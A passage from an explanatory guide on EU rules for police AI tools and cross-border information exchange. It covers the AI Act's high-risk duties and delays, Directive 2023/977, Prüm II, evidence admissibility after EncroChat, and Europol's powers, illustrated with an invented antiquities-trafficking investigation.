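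A force can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If officers used a general-purpose chatbot to rank suspects, the force could take on the provider's duties. The original developer would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the force might have to document a model whose training data it had never seen.

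### Registration and supervision

Providers and police register high-risk systems for law enforcement in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Only the Commission and the supervising authorities can read it, so journalists and defence lawyers cannot look up which force uses which tool. The entry for an exempt police tool does not have to give the reason for the exemption.

Each country must assign supervision of high-risk police tools to its data-protection authority or an equally independent body. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU agencies such as Europol. If police develop a tool themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises, but the supervisor must be able to see it immediately on request. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the supervisor if they need them for their work.

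The Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A police force that buys such a system still answers to its national supervisor for how the force uses it.

In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police may start using a high-risk system before it has passed the normal checks. They must request authorisation during or immediately after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop and discard the results.

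### Research, training and testing

The Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a system goes into service. A university could therefore develop a network-ranking method without meeting the high-risk duties, though data-protection law would still apply. This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

Article 60 allows such tests outside a supervised scheme, but the supervising authority must approve the provider's plan. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to another six. Participants must normally consent. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on participants, and police must delete their data afterwards.

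That condition rules out much of what police might call a pilot. In the example investigation, if officers search the director's home because a test version of the tool ranked the director highly, the test has had a negative effect. A force could instead run the tool on closed cases and compare its results with what investigators proved. The force would still need a legal basis under national law to reuse those files.

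Article 59 also allows developers to reuse personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise the development of AI for a limited time. The reuse must be for certain projects in the public interest, including public safety. Developers must show that anonymised or artificial data would not be enough, keep the personal data in an isolated environment, and delete them at the end. The work must not lead to decisions about the people in the data. Police also need a specific EU or national law for this, so the sandbox does not allow them to train a model on witness statements when no statute permits it.

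Article 4a, which the EU added in 2026, allows providers and users to process special categories of data to test for discrimination if this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. They must protect the data, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A police force that wanted to compare error rates across ethnic groups would therefore have to run the test itself rather than send the ethnicity data to its software vendor.

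### The new dates

The AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), changed the Act's timetable. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including crime prediction based solely on profiling and untargeted face scraping |
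| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful police work involving the latter |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the police uses in point 6 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

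The August 2030 date could matter most. If a provider puts a network tool into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the high-risk duties need not apply until then. The omnibus's preamble extends this to later copies of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore supply one police force in 2027 and sell the unchanged product to others in 2029 without meeting the duties.

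### Objections to the exemptions and the delay

Civil-society groups criticised the Article 6(3) exemption during negotiations on the Act because it lets companies decide whether their own products are exempt. The rule on profiling addresses much of this criticism for tools that rank people. It helps less where the provider can dispute whether a system profiles anyone, as with tools that analyse adverts. A wrong classification could go unnoticed in those cases, because the public cannot see the registration and the supervisor must know to ask for the provider's reasoning.

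Police have a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because publishing which sites a tool monitors or which signals raise a score could help traffickers avoid it. But this does not explain why the public cannot be told that a force uses a ranking tool, or who supplied it. A short public entry could disclose both facts without revealing how to evade the software.

The European Commission defends the narrow high-risk list as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most systems. This argument is convincing for translation and image matching. Requiring full documentation for every translation program would take time away from checking tools whose results can lead police to someone's home.

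Opinion on the delay was divided. A coalition of 127 civil-society organisations, trade unions and public-interest groups urged the Commission to halt the omnibus plans, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 businesses, by contrast, joined the lobbying for a two-year pause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes do not go far enough, since they are largely cosmetic and mainly buy time.

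EU lawmakers justified the postponement by citing late technical standards and countries that had not set up their supervisory authorities. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines. Without standards, a police force would struggle to tell whether a vendor had tested its tool well enough, and might pay for work it later had to repeat.

Lawmakers stated that they did not intend to reduce protection. The LED already requires impact assessments, logs and limits on profiling, so police tools are still regulated in the meantime. But those duties fall mainly on police, while the AI Act would also make vendors test their training data and disclose error rates. Late standards justify starting the vendor duties later, but they are a weaker reason to let unchanged products wait until 2030 to comply, more than two years after the duties begin. A police force buying a tool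 now could close much of that gap by writing the same requirements into its contract.

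## How does police information move between EU countries?

Police in one EU country mostly get information from another by sending a request to its contact point or running an automated search that shows whether a database there holds a match. Neither method lets officers browse another force's files or creates a common dataset for an AI tool to analyse.

### A request from country A to country D

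In the example investigation, the art-crime unit in country A has linked a seller of figurines to a firm, and the firm to its director. Suppose the company record lists an address in country D for the director. The unit wants to know whether police there have dealt with the director in connection with antiquities.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/977* (2023) governs requests for information between police in different EU countries. It replaced rules from 2006 that police rarely used, partly because they were unclear. Under the directive, each country has a single point of contact, an office that receives foreign requests at any hour, collects the information and sends the answer.

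Country A's contact point normally sends the request. The art-crime unit may send it directly if country A has designated the unit to do so, but must usually copy in the contact point. The request must describe the facts and the offence, specify the information the unit wants, and explain how the director is connected to the case. It must also give objective reasons for believing country D has the information.

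A high ranking from the tool is weak support for a request to another EU country, as it is when police ask a court for access to private records. The unit should instead cite the match between the seller's figurines and the stolen pieces, and the company records that link the seller to the director's firm. The address gives the unit a reason to ask country D, but not to send the same question to every other EU country.

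### How quickly country D must answer

The deadline depends on whether the request is urgent and how country D can get the information:

| Request | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Urgent, and police or the contact point can open the database themselves | 8 hours |
| Urgent, but they must ask another public authority or a private party | 3 calendar days |
| Any other request | 7 calendar days |

The time limit for responding starts when country D's contact point receives the request. It pauses if the contact point must ask country A for clarification to avoid refusing the request, and resumes when country A replies.

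A request is urgent if the information is essential to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security, or necessary to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. It is also urgent if a decision on keeping someone in detention may depend on the information, or if the information matters to a criminal case and will soon lose its relevance.

A search for a woman whose trafficker has threatened to kill her is clearly urgent. A routine question about the director could become urgent if the seller were about to ship the figurines abroad.

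The directive does not require Country D to use coercive measures to find an answer. Its police might check their own files or ask another authority, but they do not have to search the director's home or force a bank to hand over payment records.

### Equal access, but under different national laws

Country D must give foreign police access to information under conditions equivalent to those for its own police. If a detective in country D can obtain a burglary file without a judge's approval, country D may not require that approval just because the request came from country A. If its own detectives need a judge's approval, the contact point must seek it for the foreign request too.

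Judges must be on call for the contact point day and night. Country D may miss the deadline if the judge needs longer, but it must immediately tell country A why and how long it expects the delay to last.

Police can therefore still get different results across the EU under equivalent access. The directive standardises how they request information, but national law still largely determines what they can obtain. Police in country C could answer a request within a day, while the same request in country D could need a judge's approval first. A network tool that relies on the answers may show more connections in countries with looser access rules, even if traffickers are equally active elsewhere.

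Country D may refuse only for reasons on a closed list:

- It doesn't have the information, or the request doesn't meet the directive's requirements.
- A judge whose authorisation its law requires has refused.
- The personal data fall outside the permitted categories, or are inaccurate, incomplete or out of date.
- Sharing would harm essential national-security interests, a live investigation, someone's safety or, unduly, a company's important interests.
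- The conduct is not a crime in country D, or carries a maximum prison sentence of one year or less there.
- Another country supplied the information and has not agreed to its release.

If a ground for refusal affects only part of the answer, country D must send the rest. It must also give its reasons for withholding that part within the normal deadline.

The condition about the offence could matter more for cultural goods and wildlife than for human trafficking. EU law requires every country to set a maximum sentence of at least five years for human trafficking. National laws on selling antiquities without the right papers vary more, so conduct that police in country A investigate as smuggling might be a minor offence in country D.

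An annex to the Europol Regulation lists the permitted categories of personal data, and it allows fewer kinds of data about victims and witnesses than about suspects. If police in country D know the director only as the victim of a burglary, they can send fewer kinds of data about the director than they could about a suspected smuggler.

### Sharing without a request

Police in one EU country may also send information to police in another without being asked. For serious offences, they must do so if they have objective reasons to believe that the information could be relevant to the other country's police. The directive's lists of serious offences include all five kinds of trafficking. The duty does not apply if a judge refuses authorisation, or if sharing would harm an ongoing investigation or another interest protected by the refusal rules.

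"Could be relevant" is a low threshold. If a tool in country D produced 1,000 possible links to dealers in country A, police might feel obliged to send them all. But a link that no officer has checked does little to establish the objective reasons the directive requires. The quality rules also apply when police share on their own initiative, so a sensible procedure would require an officer to find a reason other than the tool's score before sending a name.

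### SIENA as the normal channel

SIENA (Secure Information Exchange Network Application) is a messaging system run by Europol. Directive (EU) 2023/977 makes it the default channel for requests, answers and information sent without a request. Countries have until 12 June 2027 to put this rule into national law, a later deadline than for the rest of the directive.

Police may use a channel other than SIENA if an urgent case temporarily requires it, if SIENA fails, or if the exchange involves a country outside the EU or an international organisation. All police forces that might take part in exchanges must have a direct connection to SIENA, including on mobile devices where appropriate.

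Europol is not automatically a recipient of information sent through SIENA. Officers must assess in each case whether Europol needs a copy, and must pass on any restrictions with it. If country D's information originally came from country C, police need country C's consent before sending it to Europol.

Each contact point also has a case-management system, which records requests, answers and refusals, and checks incoming requests against other information available to the contact point. The contact point may keep personal data in the system only while it needs them for its tasks. It must review whether it still needs them within six months of the end of an exchange, and regularly afterwards. Police can keep the information longer in a criminal file if national law permits, but the contact point may not build a permanent archive of answers from other countries to train a model.

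### Which countries have put the directive into law

Countries had to put most of the directive into national law by 12 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. The Commission then opened cases against 18 countries, listed in BTA's *EC Calls on Bulgaria to Transpose Directive on Information Exchange*, by sending them letters of formal notice. If a country does not comply, the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion and then ask the EU Court of Justice to impose financial sanctions.

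*Current Infringement Proceedings in Justice and Home Affairs* (Wahl, 2025) reports that the European Commission sent reasoned opinions to five countries in October 2025. Three more followed on 11 March 2026, according to *Portugal* (Lusa, 2026).

| Reported step | Countries |
|---|---|
| Not among the 18 that received a letter | Austria, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden |
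| Letter of formal notice | Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia |
| Reasoned opinion, 8 October 2025 | Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Poland, Spain |
| Reasoned opinion, 11 March 2026 | Bulgaria, France, Portugal |

The table shows steps in the European Commission's cases, so countries may have completed their laws since those steps. The home-affairs section of the Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) contains no new step on this directive.

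A country can receive a reasoned opinion even if it has some of the required law in place. According to the European Commission's *March infringements package*, Bulgaria, France and Portugal had notified some of their measures. An officer in country A should still check country D's current law before relying on a seven-day answer.

### Searching foreign databases under Prüm II

A request works best when police already know who they are asking about. If they have only a fingerprint from a packing crate, they need to find out which country can match it to a person.

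EU countries exchange police information through automated searches under the Prüm system, named after the German town where seven countries signed the original treaty in 2005. *Regulation (EU) 2024/982* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), known as Prüm II, extends the system. The searchable data are DNA profiles, fingerprints, certain vehicle registration data, facial images and police records, according to the European Parliament (2024).

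Under Prüm II, the fingerprint from the crate would go through these steps:

1. An investigator asks country A's national contact point for a search, and the contact point records the justification.
2. A central router, run by the EU's IT agency eu-LISA, sends the fingerprint to the databases of the countries that country A wants to search.
3. Each database compares the fingerprint automatically and returns a hit or no hit. A hit comes with a reference number but no name.
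4. A qualified person in country A compares the prints and confirms or rejects the match.
5. Country A describes the facts and the offence, so that country D can judge whether releasing the data would be proportionate. A person in country D then decides whether to release them.
6. Country D sends the core data, normally within 48 hours. These include the person's name and date of birth, if available, and details of the case in which police took the fingerprint.

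If country A wants the rest of the case file, it has to make another request. Eucrim's *Prüm II Regulation Enters Into Force* explains that the human decision in country D was one of the European Parliament's demands.

DNA searches follow the same basic pattern. Searches of facial images return a list of likely candidates, and someone in the requesting country must decide whether any of them is a match. Police may search facial images only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least one year in the requesting country.

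Police normally search vehicle records by registration or chassis number. Prüm II also lets them search by an owner's identity. EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes political agreement on automated data exchange for police co-operation* (2023) describes these as searches using "the identity data of criminals". The final rules allow them for suspects and convicted people, if the law of the country that holds the data permits it.

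None of these searches would find a figurine from its photograph or a seller from a username. They are more useful in firearms or drugs cases, where police may recover fingerprints or DNA from a package, and in human-trafficking cases, where they may need to identify someone. If national law allows it, police can also use every category of data to search for missing people or identify human remains.

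### A voluntary index of police records

The European Police Records Index System (EPRIS) would let police check whether another country has a record on a suspect or convicted person. Countries that choose to take part must provide an index that contains people's names, aliases, dates of birth, nationalities, countries of birth and genders, where available, but no case files.

The index stores the names as pseudonymised codes that software can compare. EUR-Lex's *Police cooperation automated search and exchange of data* explains that EPRIS sends a query to the national indexes and manages their automated responses. If there is a match, the investigator can send a follow-up request through SIENA, giving reasons. Country D then decides whether to share the record.

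Pseudonymisation hides a name from anyone who reads the index, but it doesn't prevent officers from confusing two people who share it. Suppose each of ten national indexes lists 300 other people with the director's name. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, the chance that at least one of them shares the director's exact birth date is about 15%. Nationality and country of birth would remove some false matches, but an officer would still need to confirm the person's identity.

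An EPRIS match could give the art-crime unit a better reason than an address to ask country D about the director. The match would still not show whether the director had smuggled antiquities or committed an unrelated offence years ago.

### What police can use now

Prüm II entered into force in April 2024, but its new systems, the router and EPRIS, start operating only on dates that the Commission sets in later decisions.

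The older Prüm system covers DNA, fingerprints and vehicle registrations. All 27 EU countries have reported implementing its legal rules, according to the Council of the European Union's *Implementation of the provisions on information exchange of the “Prüm Decisions”* (2026). This doesn't guarantee that every pair of countries has a working connection. Before starting automated searches in a category, a country should complete a questionnaire, a pilot run and an evaluation visit.

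Countries also declare how many fingerprint searches they can handle each day. These limits, and the need for a person to confirm matches, make the older system poorly suited to an AI tool that would automatically check thousands of people.

The Europol reform proposed in June 2026 would amend Prüm II, as the title of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) shows.

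### Conditions that travel with the data

Under Article 9(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), police who send personal data to another EU country must tell the recipient about any specific conditions their own country's law sets for using the data. The receiving police must comply with these conditions, which typically ban using the data for another purpose or passing them to someone else.

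Under Article 9(4), a country sending data to police elsewhere in the EU may attach only the conditions it would apply to a similar transmission at home. Country D can't ban machine analysis by country A simply because country A is foreign, but it can probably pass on a ban that also binds its own police.

Even two German states could attach different conditions when sending data from home surveillance to country A, because Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia have different rules on analysing such data.

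The country that first supplied the information also keeps some control over it. If country A receives information from country D and country B later asks for it, country A needs country D's consent before passing it on. If some of the links in a graph come from country D, a unit in country A therefore can't send country B the whole graph without that consent.

Article 7 of the LED also applies here, so the sender must check data before sharing them and report errors afterwards. For example, Country D might confirm the director's address from an official register but mark a supposed link to the dealer as an officer's opinion.

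Directive (EU) 2023/977 does not give country A the right to use country D's answer as evidence in court. Country D may consent to that use when it sends the answer or later.

### What these rules allow an AI tool to do

An analyst in country A may add country D's answer to a graph if country A's law permits the analysis and country D's conditions do not rule it out. The resulting dataset contains information that police obtained for a specific case. Prüm searches can help police identify which country to ask, but do not authorise them to copy that country's database.

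Neither the directive nor the Prüm rules authorise pooling EU police files into one dataset for machine analysis. A request must specify what information is wanted and why, and a Prüm search returns only a limited response, after which people decide what else to release. Under the directive, countries also have no duty to store information solely to provide it to others.

Countries can agree on closer cooperation, including through bilateral arrangements, as long as they respect EU law. Two countries that wanted a joint analysis database would need a legal basis outside these two instruments, and it would have to set limits on the data and the analysis. The June 2026 proposal would create a new arrangement, the Police Shared Data Space.

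A serious argument for pooling data is that a network tool is supposed to find people whom investigators do not yet suspect, but a request usually requires police to know whom or what they are asking about. If country B's answer leads to country C, and country C's answer leads to country D, three routine requests could take 21 days even if every country meets its deadline, and the seller's listing may be gone by then.

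A less intrusive option would let each country search its own data. Country A could send photographs of the stolen figurines to other countries where it has reason to expect a match, and ask them to report only relevant results. This would avoid copying thousands of unrelated records, but it could miss a pattern visible only in the combined data.

The directive only partly supports this approach. It covers criminal intelligence, so country A can request a link that country D's software has already found and police have stored. But it does not clearly require country D to run a new analysis for country A.

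### What the tool must record

To respect country D's conditions, the tool must keep them attached to the names it extracts and the links it creates. An analyst who sees only a line between two people on a screen won't see a note in the original SIENA message.

This invented record shows what country A's tool would need to store with country D's answer:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender and original source | Police in country D, from their own file |
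| Request and purpose | Investigation into the stolen figurines |
| Restrictions on use | No use for other offences |
| Sharing and court use | Ask country D before sharing; no consent to use as evidence |
| Person's role | Burglary victim in 2019 |
| Reliability | Address confirmed; link to the dealer is an officer's opinion |
| Time limits | Date received, next review and deletion date |
| Results that depend on the answer | Every link and score calculated with it |

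If a link depends on two records, police may use it only for purposes that both records allow:

U(link) = U(record 1) ∩ U(record 2)

U means the permitted uses, and ∩ means the uses that both records allow. If one record may be used for any trafficking case and the other only for the figurine case, police may use the link between them only for the figurine case. If they later find independent evidence for the link, they can rely on that evidence under its own conditions.

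Scores are harder to handle, because a record can change the score of someone it doesn't mention. In the original example, the graph ran from the dealer to the seller, then to the firm and its director. The seller's betweenness score was two-thirds. Suppose country D's answer adds a link between the director and the dealer. The dealer and the firm now have two equally short connections, one through the seller and one through the director. The seller's score falls to one-sixth.

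Country D's answer contains no information about the seller, but the seller's new score depends on it. If country D does not allow its answer to be used in another case, the tool must leave out country D's information there and recalculate every affected score, not just hide the director's name.

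## Can shared intelligence and AI output be used as evidence?

Courts can use shared intelligence as evidence if the country that supplied it agrees, or if a prosecutor or judge obtains it through a formal request. The court then applies national law to decide whether to admit it. No EU rule excludes AI output as such, but a link or score proves little unless the defence can examine the records and the method behind it.

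### Why a police answer is not yet evidence

Suppose police in country D tell the art-crime unit that the director once stored antiquities for the dealer. The unit can act on this at once, for example by looking for the storage company. But the prosecutor needs country D's consent to use the information as evidence in a court in country A, and country D's law may require a judicial request first.

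Police can often share a file without asking a judge, and what they share may only summarise what an informant said. In court, that summary could help convict someone, so the defence will want to know who gave the information and how police obtained it. But Country D may have an informant or an open investigation to protect.

The unit can often avoid the problem by treating the answer as a lead and finding its own evidence. An invoice from the storage company would also be better evidence than a police officer's summary.

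### The European Investigation Order

A European Investigation Order (EIO) is a judicial decision that one EU country uses to ask another to carry out a particular measure, such as searching a warehouse or questioning a witness. A country can also use an EIO to request evidence that the other country already holds. Directive 2014/41/EU has governed these orders since 2017, and every EU country except Denmark and Ireland takes part.

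A judge, court, investigating judge or public prosecutor issues a European Investigation Order (EIO). Police may draw one up if national law allows, but one of those authorities must validate it. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the issuing authority must have the power to order the same measure in a similar domestic case. A suspect can also ask for an EIO, so the director could seek the file showing that country D's police knew them only as a burglary victim.

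Country D normally has 30 days to decide whether to recognise the order and another 90 to carry it out. That is slower than the seven days for a routine police request, though evidence country D already holds should arrive sooner.

An EIO is harder to refuse than a police request. Country D may refuse a police request because the conduct is not a crime there, but it generally can't refuse an EIO for a file it already has on that ground. For other measures, it also can't use that ground if the offence is listed and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in country A. The list includes all five kinds of trafficking. Country D may still refuse for other reasons, such as a serious risk to fundamental rights.

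Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, dealt with 6,711 cases involving European Investigation Orders (EIOs) in 2025, about 7% more than in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European judicial cooperation* (2026).

### Joint investigation teams

Countries that expect to exchange evidence for months can set up a joint investigation team. Their authorities sign an agreement on the team's purpose, members and duration. Members can then share evidence directly, without a European Investigation Order (EIO) for each item.

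A joint investigation team from countries A and D could pool the evidence its members gather about the stolen figurines. The purpose stated in the team's agreement limits what members may do with that evidence, so a team formed for one theft could not load every antiquities file in both countries into a network analysis tool. If the team needs evidence from country B, which has not joined, it has to send country B a European Investigation Order (EIO).

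### Orders sent directly to online services

If a marketplace in another country holds the seller's details, the prosecutor can now often obtain them without going through that country's authorities. The e-Evidence Regulation (EU) 2023/1543 has applied since 18 August 2026 everywhere in the EU except Denmark. It created the European Production Order, which requires a service to hand over data, and the European Preservation Order, which requires it to keep data it might otherwise delete.

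The regulation applies to communication services, domain-name services, and platforms that let users communicate or store data as a defining part of the service. Many marketplaces therefore fall under it, but banks and other financial services do not. As Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* explains, an order covers only data the service has already stored when the order arrives, so it can't be used to monitor a seller's future messages.

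The conditions for a production order depend on the data:

| Data | Who must issue or validate the order | Which offences |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data, such as a name and address | Judge or prosecutor | Any crime |
| Data sought only to identify a user, such as an IP address | Judge or prosecutor | Any crime |
| Other traffic data, such as when and where someone sent messages | Judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, plus some listed offences |
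| Content, such as messages and photographs | Judge | The same |

Human trafficking always meets the three-year threshold. If national law punishes the sale of undocumented antiquities below that threshold, investigators could obtain the seller's name but not the seller's messages. The order must also be necessary and proportionate, and must normally identify the account, so a request for everyone who sells figurines would not qualify.

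The service normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. It must preserve data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. Fines for services that don't comply can reach 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

No authority in the service provider's country reviews an order for subscriber data before the provider receives it, as ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out* points out. For content and most traffic data, the issuing authority must notify that country, which can object on limited grounds. The issuing authority does not have to give notice if it reasonably believes that the crime took place in its own country and that the person whose data it seeks lives there.

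Ireland takes part in this regulation, although it stayed out of the EIO. Its participation matters because many large technology companies have their European base there. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) predicts that the country will become central to investigations across the EU.

### The first months of e-Evidence

According to *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, authorities had begun sending orders by late September 2026, but some countries were still adopting the national laws they needed. Although the regulation applies directly, countries decide which of their authorities may issue and enforce orders, and how.

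France was among the countries that were late. Loupia (2026), in *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques*, reports that French magistrates could not use the orders because France lacked the necessary national law, while their German and Italian colleagues could. A trafficking investigation might therefore get a username identified in ten days if German prosecutors led it, but not if French prosecutors did.

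In March, the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 countries that had not reported full implementation of the accompanying directive, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August and Most of Europe* (2026). The directive requires services to name an office or representative to receive orders. Eurojust has since opened a help desk, the e-Evidence Hub, which advises on whether an order is feasible and helps authorities draft it. It is too early to know how often services will refuse orders or how courts will treat the data.

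### What the EU court decided about EncroChat

The leading case on cross-border evidence concerns EncroChat, an encrypted telephone service popular with criminals. In 2020 a French-Dutch joint investigation team broke into the network and intercepted millions of messages. The operation led to more than 6,500 arrests, according to the European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025).

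Germany was not in the team. The eucrim article *ECJ ruled in EncroChat case* describes how Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office retrieved German users' data from a Europol server. Frankfurt prosecutors then sent France EIOs asking for consent to use the data in court, so the German police had the messages as intelligence before prosecutors had permission to use them as evidence. A Berlin court trying a man known as M.N. for drug trafficking doubted that the orders were lawful and referred the case to the CJEU.

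In case C-670/22, the CJEU ruled in 2024 that a prosecutor may issue an EIO for evidence another country already holds, if a prosecutor could order the transfer of such evidence between two domestic cases. This applied even though German law would have required a judge to approve the original interception. The prosecutor had to meet every condition that German law sets for a domestic transfer, but did not need specific grounds to suspect each person concerned unless German law required them. The prosecutor also could not review whether France had gathered the evidence lawfully.

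The court was stricter about the interception itself. France should have notified Germany when it intercepted telephones on German soil. A notified country has 96 hours to object, according to Computer Weekly's *Germany European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat*. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *EncroChat* (2024), states that this duty protects the people under surveillance as well as the other country's sovereignty.

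The most important part of the CJEU's EncroChat ruling for AI tools is that a criminal court must disregard evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. France had cited defence secrecy in refusing to disclose how it obtained the messages, so EncroChat defendants had an obvious argument that they could not comment on them effectively. The CJEU left national courts to decide whether that argument succeeds in each case.

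EDRi's *Mass hacking and fundamental rights* calls the judgment a missed opportunity. It notes that the court separated the prosecutor's decision to request data from the later debate about whether the data are intact. This is practical, because a prosecutor often can't test data before receiving them. But it leaves the trial court as the main safeguard, and that court can check the data only if someone has kept the information needed to do so.

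### Admissibility remains mostly national

The EU's treaties allow it to set minimum rules on the mutual admissibility of evidence, but it has not adopted a general set. In *Opinion of Advocate General Capeta*, Capeta (2023) advised the CJEU in the EncroChat case that admissibility was a matter for national law, subject to the rights of the defence. The duty to disregard evidence limits national law on this point but does not replace it.

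Germany and Lithuania show how much results could differ. German courts generally weigh a breach of the rules against the seriousness of the crime, so they do not exclude all unlawfully obtained evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that courts could use EncroChat messages to prove serious offences.

Lithuania's code of criminal procedure accepts as evidence only data that the authorities obtained lawfully and that the court can verify. *Europos Sąjungos Teisingumo Teismo 2024 m. balandžio 30 d. sprendimas EncroChat byloje*, an article on Lithuanian law, argues that EncroChat messages do not meet this standard because the accused cannot respond effectively without the essential technical details of the hack. This is a scholar's reading, not a ruling, but it is persuasive because the code makes verification a condition of admission. A match score from software whose workings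 are secret would face the same difficulty.

### What the defence would need to see

The EncroChat judgment concerned intercepted messages and interpreted the European Investigation Order (EIO) directive, so it applies directly to a network graph only if one country obtains the graph from another through an EIO. If police build the graph themselves, national law and the general right to a fair trial govern its use. In both cases, the accused needs to know how the software produced the graph.

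A great deal depends on what the prosecutor uses the graph for. If it only led police to the seller, and photographs prove that the figurines are the stolen ones, the graph has little influence on the verdict. If it is the only thing connecting the director to the seller's account, the defence would need to see much more:

| What the defence needs | What it might find |
|---|---|
| The original records and the dates police copied them | The news report named the dealer as a witness |
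| The evidence for each link | The software relied on a shared surname |
| The data, software and model versions behind the result | An update has since removed the link |
| Error rates on comparable records | The developer tested only English names, but the director's is Greek |
| Other possible matches and officers' corrections | Another person scored almost as high |

A graph changes as records are added, so a printout made for the trial may differ from what the officer saw when deciding to search the seller's home. In the earlier example, one new record cut the seller's betweenness score from two-thirds to one-sixth.

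Error rates need careful explanation too, because of the base-rate problem. Suppose the software compares the seller's profile with the director's company record and reports a match. In tests, it reported a match for 90% of pairs that belonged to the same person and 0.1% of pairs that did not. The match multiplies the odds that the seller is the director by 900:

odds after the match = odds before the match × (0.90 / 0.001)

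If 2,000 people could equally well have run the account, the odds that the suspect ran it start at 1 to 1,999, and the match raises them to 900 to 1,999, a probability of about 31%. If a delivery address had already narrowed the field to ten people, the same match would raise the probability to about 99%. An expert who told the court only that the software wrongly matches one pair in a thousand would leave out the probability that the suspect ran the account, which the judges most need to know.

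A betweenness score is even weaker evidence because it measures a position in a graph, not a probability. A prosecutor could use it to explain why police looked at the seller, but it does not show that the seller knew the figurines were stolen.

Software vendors can fairly object that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and police may want to keep their methods from traffickers. How much to disclose depends on whether a person can check the result without the software. If two documents contain the same telephone number, the defence needs the documents, not the source code. If the link between two records can't be explained without the model, an independent expert should at least be able to test the model, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary. A prosecutor who can't allow that would do better to leave out the model's score and prove the connection another way.

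Directive 2012/13/EU entitles defendants to see the material evidence that the authorities hold, whether it helps or harms their case, with narrow exceptions. The directive does not specify whether test results and model versions count as material evidence. A police force that wants to use AI output in court should therefore save them from the start, because they may be impossible to reconstruct two years later.

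### Proposed changes to the EIO

The European Commission wants to replace the EIO directive with a revised version. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is one of four proposals in the June 2026 criminal-justice package. Parliament and the Council must examine the proposals before they can become law, according to the European Judicial Network's *Revision of the Eurojust Regulation and EIO Directive proposed* (2026).

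Article 35 would create a standard procedure for using police information as evidence, where national law or the sender's conditions require consent. A prosecutor or judge in country A would send country D a form. Country D would have 14 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10, and would have to agree unless one of these grounds applied:

- Its own courts could not admit the information in similar proceedings.
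- Consent would prejudice a pending criminal case or seriously harm essential national interests.
- The information no longer meets the conditions for sharing, for example because it is inaccurate or out of date.

The last ground could apply to AI output. For example, if country D had supplied a link between the director and the dealer and later found that its software had confused two people, it could refuse consent. Under the preamble, country A should ask again for each new use, so consent for the figurine trial would not cover a later money-laundering trial.

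Under the proposal, country A would also need country D's consent before passing evidence obtained through an EIO to any other country. If national law requires a judge to authorise a measure and no judge has done so, a judge would have to validate the order.

Another change would address a difficulty the EncroChat defendants faced. A country that receives an EIO for evidence it already holds would have to let the people affected challenge how its authorities gathered that evidence, on the same terms as in a domestic case. A German defendant could then contest a French interception in France. This would be an improvement, although the defendant would need a second lawyer in France to bring the challenge.

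Fair Trials, a group that campaigns for defendants' rights, had urged the Commission in February to provide meaningful ways to challenge cross-border evidence and not to base the reform on efficiency alone. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, partly because it considers the changes mainly technical. That description doesn't fit Article 35 very well, since getting material from police files into court faster could decide whether someone is convicted.

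The proposal keeps the existing rule that courts must respect the rights of the defence when they assess evidence from an EIO. It leaves admissibility to national law and sets no specific conditions for AI output. Even if country D consented within 14 days to the use of its network graph, a court in country A could still rule the graph inadmissible.

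## What may Europol hold and analyse today?

Europol may hold and analyse personal data about serious crime if it can place each person in a recognised category, such as suspect, victim or witness. Since 2022 it may also keep large datasets for up to three years while it sorts the people in them into these categories, and in some investigations it may analyse a dataset without sorting the people in it.

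These rules come from the 2016 Europol Regulation, which EU lawmakers amended in 2022 and 2025. They stay in force while Parliament and the Council consider the replacement that the European Commission proposed in June 2026.

The regulation covers all five kinds of trafficking, normally when a crime affects at least two EU countries. The figurine case in the example investigation spans four, so Europol could analyse it. Europol could not arrest the seller or search the director's home.

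### Where Europol gets its data

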